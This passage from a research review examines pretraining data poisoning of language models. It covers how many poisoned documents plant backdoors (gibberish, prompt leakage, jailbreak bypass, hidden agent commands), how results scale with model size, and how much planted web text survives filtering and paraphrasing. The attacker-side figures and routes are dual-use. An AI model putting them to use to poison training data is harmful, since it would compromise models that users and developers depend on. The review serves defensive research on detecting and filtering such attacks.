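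*The 'Sure' Trap* found a threshold of roughly 50 examples for a backdoor whose poison contained only harmless, cooperative answers, about a twentieth of the number needed for hidden tool calls. An estimate of this threshold from fine-tuning therefore can't replace a pretraining experiment on the same behaviour.

Fine-tuning also limits how much poison an attacker can use. According to *SilentCall*, the clean examples keep the backdoor tied to its trigger, so an attacker needs enough poison to plant the behaviour but no more than the amount of clean data. This upper limit doesn't matter in pretraining, where clean text outnumbers poison by at least a thousand to one in most of the experiments.

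It is even less certain whether fine-tuned backdoors, such as those in the sleeper agents, predict how well pretraining backdoors survive post-training, because no one has planted the same backdoor in pretraining and in fine-tuning and compared the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that training from scratch may work very differently from fine-tuning a trained model.

Synthetic documents bring fine-tuning closer to pretraining, because the model learns from prose by next-token prediction. Hu and colleagues used declarations to show that the method can carry over to pretraining. In both settings, a model can act on a rule it has only read about. The number of documents does not carry over, since Hu and colleagues' main results took more than ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used per claim in a finished model.

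### Harmless backdoors in production models

Developers of large models already pay for training runs that outside researchers can't afford. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these developers include harmless backdoors in the runs at several poison rates, then test which ones work at the end of the training pipeline. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to Google's 2023 technical report on its PaLM 2 model and to a 2024 survey of open problems in AI safety.

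A developer might teach a model to end its answer with a meaningless phrase whenever a secret string appears in the prompt. The developer could plant ten such strings, each in a different number of documents, to estimate the minimum number needed to teach a real model that behaviour. Ten more strings that never appear in the data would serve as controls, so the developer would not need to train a second, clean model. If 250 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used were enough, each backdoor would take up only 420,000 of several trillion tokens.

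Requiring the backdoors to be harmless limits what developers can learn from them. Safety training doesn't discourage a model from outputting a meaningless phrase, so if a backdoor that does this survives, that is little evidence about whether one that bypasses refusals would. A developer could run a closer test by training the model to refuse some innocuous request, such as writing limericks, and planting a trigger that makes it comply. This would test whether a backdoor can survive training against the behaviour it triggers, without teaching the model anything dangerous.

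Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that developers avoid experiments in their training runs mainly because they fear side effects. Loss barely changed in Bordt and Pawelczyk's own run, which suggests that this fear is exaggerated, at least when less than 2% of the data is changed. A leaked trigger would be less worrying if it only added a phrase.

There appears to be no published report of a developer testing a harmless backdoor in a production model, but a company could run such a test without announcing it. Bordt and Pawelczyk cite Apertus, an open model from 2025, as an example of a pretraining run that included controlled experiments, though they don't mention backdoors among those experiments.

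## What do these experiments say about frontier models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The experiments give good reason to think a simple backdoor could enter a frontier base model, but no reliable estimate of how often it would still work after the developer's filtering and post-training. The poisoned models were far smaller than frontier models, and the studies' results conflict on whether larger models are easier to poison.

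### How large is the gap?

The largest models that Souly and colleagues poisoned each took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25,000 times as many. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap equals a little over six years of growth.

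Zhang and colleagues estimate that all their experiments combined took 1.75 × 10²³ operations. Even after adding the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained, the total is less than 0.1% of the figure for Grok 4.

Estimates of the compute used to train frontier models are rough. Epoch AI marks its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, as speculative. There may also be training runs larger than the largest known one. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

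Compute depends on both parameters and tokens, but only extra tokens could dilute a fixed number of poison documents. The gap in tokens is much smaller than the gap in compute, at least for models with published figures. The smaller K2-Horizon models were trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 85 times as many as the largest poisoned models. If the number of documents an attacker needs grew at the fastest rate consistent with Souly and colleagues' results, 250 documents would become about 740. Under the weaker limit, from runs that changed the amount of data but not the model size, it would be about 4,700. Either number of documents would still be a tiny share of 22 trillion tokens, but both estimates apply only to the gibberish backdoor in base models and extrapolate far beyond the tested range.

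### Are larger models easier to poison?

The table shows how each behaviour changed with model size. The fourth column gives tokens per parameter for the smallest and the largest model.

| Behaviour | Model sizes | Same at every size | Tokens per parameter | Change as models get larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent command (Hu and colleagues) | 600 million to 4 billion | Training tokens, poison rate and count | 167 → 25 | Rises from 13.1% to 92.7% with the ordinary trigger |
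| Prompt leakage (Zhang and colleagues) | 604 million to 7 billion | Training tokens and poison rate | 166 → 14 | Rises |
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | 604 million to 7 billion | Training tokens and poison rate | 166 → 14 | No clear trend |
| Preferences and false comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) | 604 million to 7 billion | Training tokens and poison rate | 166 → 14 | No clear trend |
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 600 million to 13 billion | Poison count | 20 → 20 in the main runs | About the same |
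| Preferences (Graf and colleagues) | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Poison rate | 40 → 40 | Retention after SFT falls from 40% to 14% at 0.1% poison |

The studies disagree partly because they kept different things constant. Souly and colleagues gave models of every size the same number of poison documents, so the larger models had a lower poison rate. The poison's effect stayed about the same across sizes, so larger models are easier to poison when measured by the rate an attacker needs. Graf and colleagues kept the rate constant, so their larger models saw more poison but still lost more of the preference during SFT.

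The presence of a trigger also explains part of the pattern. Both behaviours that grew with model size have a trigger, while the preferences that faded in larger models do not. Clean SFT can act directly on a preference but rarely on the response to a trigger. If larger models learn more from the same SFT examples, they would lose more of a preference and keep their backdoors. But neither the gibberish behaviour, which also has a trigger, nor the untriggered preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted show a trend with model size.

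The gibberish results may hide a trend with model size, because the backdoor worked on nearly every prompt at a poison rate of 0.1% and a larger model had little room to score higher. The measure used for the agent's command can exaggerate a trend. Suppose the command has 20 tokens and the model must get every one right. If its reliability per token rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of producing the complete command rises from 1.2% to 12%. The chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts rises from 31% to 98%.

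A modest gain in skill can look like a steep rise in vulnerability. The danger to users would still be real, but vulnerability would stop rising once models could produce the command reliably. This explanation also fits prompt leakage, because copying a long text accurately takes some skill. It doesn't fit the fading preferences, because base models of every size learned those about equally well at the highest poison rate.

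Differences in post-training may explain some of the conflict over preferences, since the two studies used different SFT data. Their model sizes also hardly overlap. Most of the fall in retention that Graf and colleagues measured came between 65 million and 709 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' smallest model had 604 million. Both sets of results would fit a steep fall in retention among very small models and no clear trend among larger ones.

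The number of tokens per parameter is harder to rule out as an explanation. In both cases where a behaviour grew with model size, the larger models also trained on fewer tokens per parameter, which could be the cause instead of size. When Hu and colleagues gave three sizes of agent the same number of tokens per parameter and the same number of poison documents, the behaviour no longer rose steadily with size. However, these were single runs, and the poison rate fell as the models grew. The ratio of tokens to parameters can't be the only cause, because it fell even further in the models of Zhang and colleagues, where gibberish and preferences showed no trend with size.

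If the larger agents were vulnerable because they trained on little text per parameter, their results would overstate the risk for models such as Olmo 3, which train on far more.

Experiments on backdoors added by fine-tuning give mixed results on how model size affects their persistence. Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models. But in the coding agents of Zhan and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than either the smaller or the larger one.

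Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter agents, but their data give little support for this. With the rare trigger, average success in 32 attempts rose from 2.1% at 600 million parameters to 10.5% at 4 billion. If the log-odds of success rise linearly with the logarithm of model size, a model with 400 billion parameters would reach about 88%. But the best of the three smallest agents reached 3.6% and the worst of the three largest reached 3.8%. A line through those two results gives only about 4% at 400 billion parameters.

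### How much planted text gets through the filters?

Most of the experiments put poison directly into the training set. Graf and colleagues studied the earlier steps with HalfLife, which multiplies the chances that planted text passes each one:

P(included) = P(page accepts text) × P(extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep it).

They applied it to public comments on web pages. To measure how common such comments are, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets. Then, without posting anything to live websites, they replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with short questions and answers favouring one brand, and ran the copies through the tools that prepare data for Olmo 3.

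| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages still left |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

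The three filtering steps together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them. A further filter for duplicate documents made no difference. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The filters assess whole pages, so a short planted comment has little effect on whether a page passes.

The final 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo 3 dataset, which is 0.067%. This comparison shows how many pages are exposed, but to reach them all, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows comments. The estimate also averages over pages with no comments. About 4% of the comments that appear on a page end up in the training data, so an attacker would need about 6,300 such comments to poison 250 pages. Nobody has shown that so little text is enough for a backdoor.

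The overall estimate of 0.13% could be considerably lower on real websites. The 3.4% counts all pages with comments, including those where a stranger can't post. In the platform survey by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments allowed posting without an account. Counting only those pages would reduce the overall estimate to about 0.03%. The simulation also left out moderators and spam filters, which would remove some comments. The results come from a single open pipeline, and a frontier developer's private filters may be stricter or more lenient.

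In the same analysis, Graf and colleagues also ruled out buying advertisements as a way to add text to the training data. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. They also loaded 10,000 pages in a browser and still found no text written by an advertiser in the pages themselves.

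Knowing the filters may not help an attacker much. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments containing false claims over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not make the comments significantly more likely to survive filtering. The original comments already looked natural, which may explain why rewording them helped so little.

### What happens when another model rewrites the text?

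Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting affects poison. They inserted the four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues into pages that had already passed the filters, split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | The trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
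| Prompt leakage | The repeated words | 1.0% |
| Bypassed refusals | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Bypassed refusals | The content of the harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Shifted preferences | The claim favouring one brand | 65.3% |

Rewriting would therefore remove almost all the poison for the two backdoors that most clearly survived post-training in Zhang and colleagues' chatbots. The jailbreak poison loses its trigger in most documents but usually keeps its harmful answer, so a model could still learn harmful content from it, though not a hidden way to unlock that content.

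Developers can also make several versions of each document, which could multiply the poison. If a developer kept the original and added four rewrites, then at the rates in the table, one preference document would become about 3.6 documents with the claim, while one gibberish document would become about 1.05. Repeated versions of one claim may teach a model less than separate claims would, but no one has tested this by training a model on such a mixture.

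The most important missing case is poisoned prose that targets agents. A paraphrase could preserve the rule that connects a situation with a command but alter the command or the server address, which would make the attack useless. But the model doing the paraphrasing might leave technical commands unchanged because changing them would make the document wrong. Graf and colleagues tested neither this kind of poisoned prose nor an ordinary trigger such as a file path.

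### Longer training and later stages

Frontier developers also train models for longer and in more stages than the researchers did. Evidence on long pretraining is limited, since Souly and colleagues trained on at most twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Halder and colleagues tracked a 774-million-parameter model over a longer run and found that the effect of random poison on clean perplexity changed steadily as training continued. They measured general damage, so their result doesn't show whether a backdoor would get stronger or weaker.

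Their results on model size also come from high poison rates, and the trend may reverse at the low rates that matter for web poisoning. In their power law for this damage, Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where ε is the poison rate, both C and a were larger for larger models. A larger C increases the damage, but a larger a reduces it, by a greater factor at lower poison rates. For example, suppose C = 1 and a = 1 for a small model, and C = 3 and a = 1.2 for a large one. The large model suffers more damage at poison rates above about 0.4% and less below that.

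Mid-training could weaken a backdoor, because it adds a long stretch of selected text after most of the poison. At Pythia's batch size, Olmo 3's mid-training and long-context stages would take about 72,000 updates, whereas Souly and colleagues tracked the decline of their language-switching backdoor for about 3,000. Over the longer period, the backdoor might disappear, or its decline might keep slowing.

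Selection can also help the attacker if poison gets into a trusted source. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training. A false article that survived there could appear in the training data more often than an ordinary web page, and a developer might use it again in a later training stage. No published experiment has measured how mid-training affects pretraining poison, and Hu and colleagues list this as an unknown.

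The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from short runs, but when xAI launched Grok 4, it appeared to present reinforcement learning as taking about as much computing time as pretraining. Training on that scale could change the weights enough to damage a backdoor even if the trigger never appears. It could also leave the backdoor in place if the model never produces the backdoor behaviour during training.

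During training on long tasks, an agent may also encounter the trigger by chance in the files and web pages it reads. If it then ran the attacker's command and failed the task, training would discourage the command, but if it still completed the task, the reward might reinforce the command. An ordinary trigger is more likely to appear this way than a rare one. None of the pretraining studies tested this.

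### What developers and a government institute say

Some of the organisations best placed to test frontier models helped write the main studies. Researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues. The paper by Souly and colleagues came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Anthropic researchers also supervised the agent experiments. None of these three papers reports a search for pretraining poison in a production model.

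In their ethics statement, Souly and colleagues defend publishing their work partly because they had not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training. They recommend research on filtering data before training and finding backdoors afterwards. They also argue that publicity helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers must choose the poison first and defenders can then adapt their search.

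That advantage depends on the defender knowing what to look for. It is clearest for attacks the defender has seen before, such as gibberish after an odd string, and much weaker for a company's file path in an ordinary technical document.

Hu and colleagues go further, warning that continued scaling may make frontier models more vulnerable. They call the relationship between persistence and known scaling laws "the most consequential open question", but acknowledge that confirming the trend would take larger pretraining runs than they could afford. Anthropic and Google DeepMind run pretraining on that scale and could test for the trend, for example with the harmless backdoors that Zhang and colleagues propose.

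### Will the risk grow?

The main argument that risk grows with scale is that developers need more text to train larger models, while attackers may not need more poisoned text. A larger crawl also includes more pages that outsiders can edit. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models scale up.

More capable models could also learn behaviours that the test models could not, possibly including the jailbreak backdoor. The consequences of poisoning are growing because more models now act as agents.

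The argument for caution is that the attacker's work can grow even if the number of documents needed stays nearly constant. If filters let through a fraction p of the planted text, an attacker who needs N documents in the training set must plant about N/p. Halving p doubles that number, whatever the size of the training set. Developers who have the compute to rewrite trillions of tokens with a language model could also use one to screen them. If N is in the thousands, a filter that removes 99% of the poison would force the attacker to plant hundreds of thousands of documents.

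An attacker also can't easily test the attack in advance. They would have to plant the text months or years before the model appears, without knowing which pages the developer will use or how post-training will change. They could try it on a small model, but experiments disagree on how model size affects poisoning, so the result would be a poor guide to what happens in a large one.

There are fairly strong reasons to worry about gibberish attacks on base models. Rewriting the training text is the most promising protection, provided that the developer doesn't also train on the original. Rewriting is less effective against attacks that instill product preferences, but SFT may be more effective against them.

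The agent's command is the hardest case to judge, because its success rises most steeply with model size and the evidence at low poison rates is weakest. A more capable model might need few enough poisoned documents for a determined attacker to supply, but no one has established how many are needed even for the 4-billion-parameter agent.
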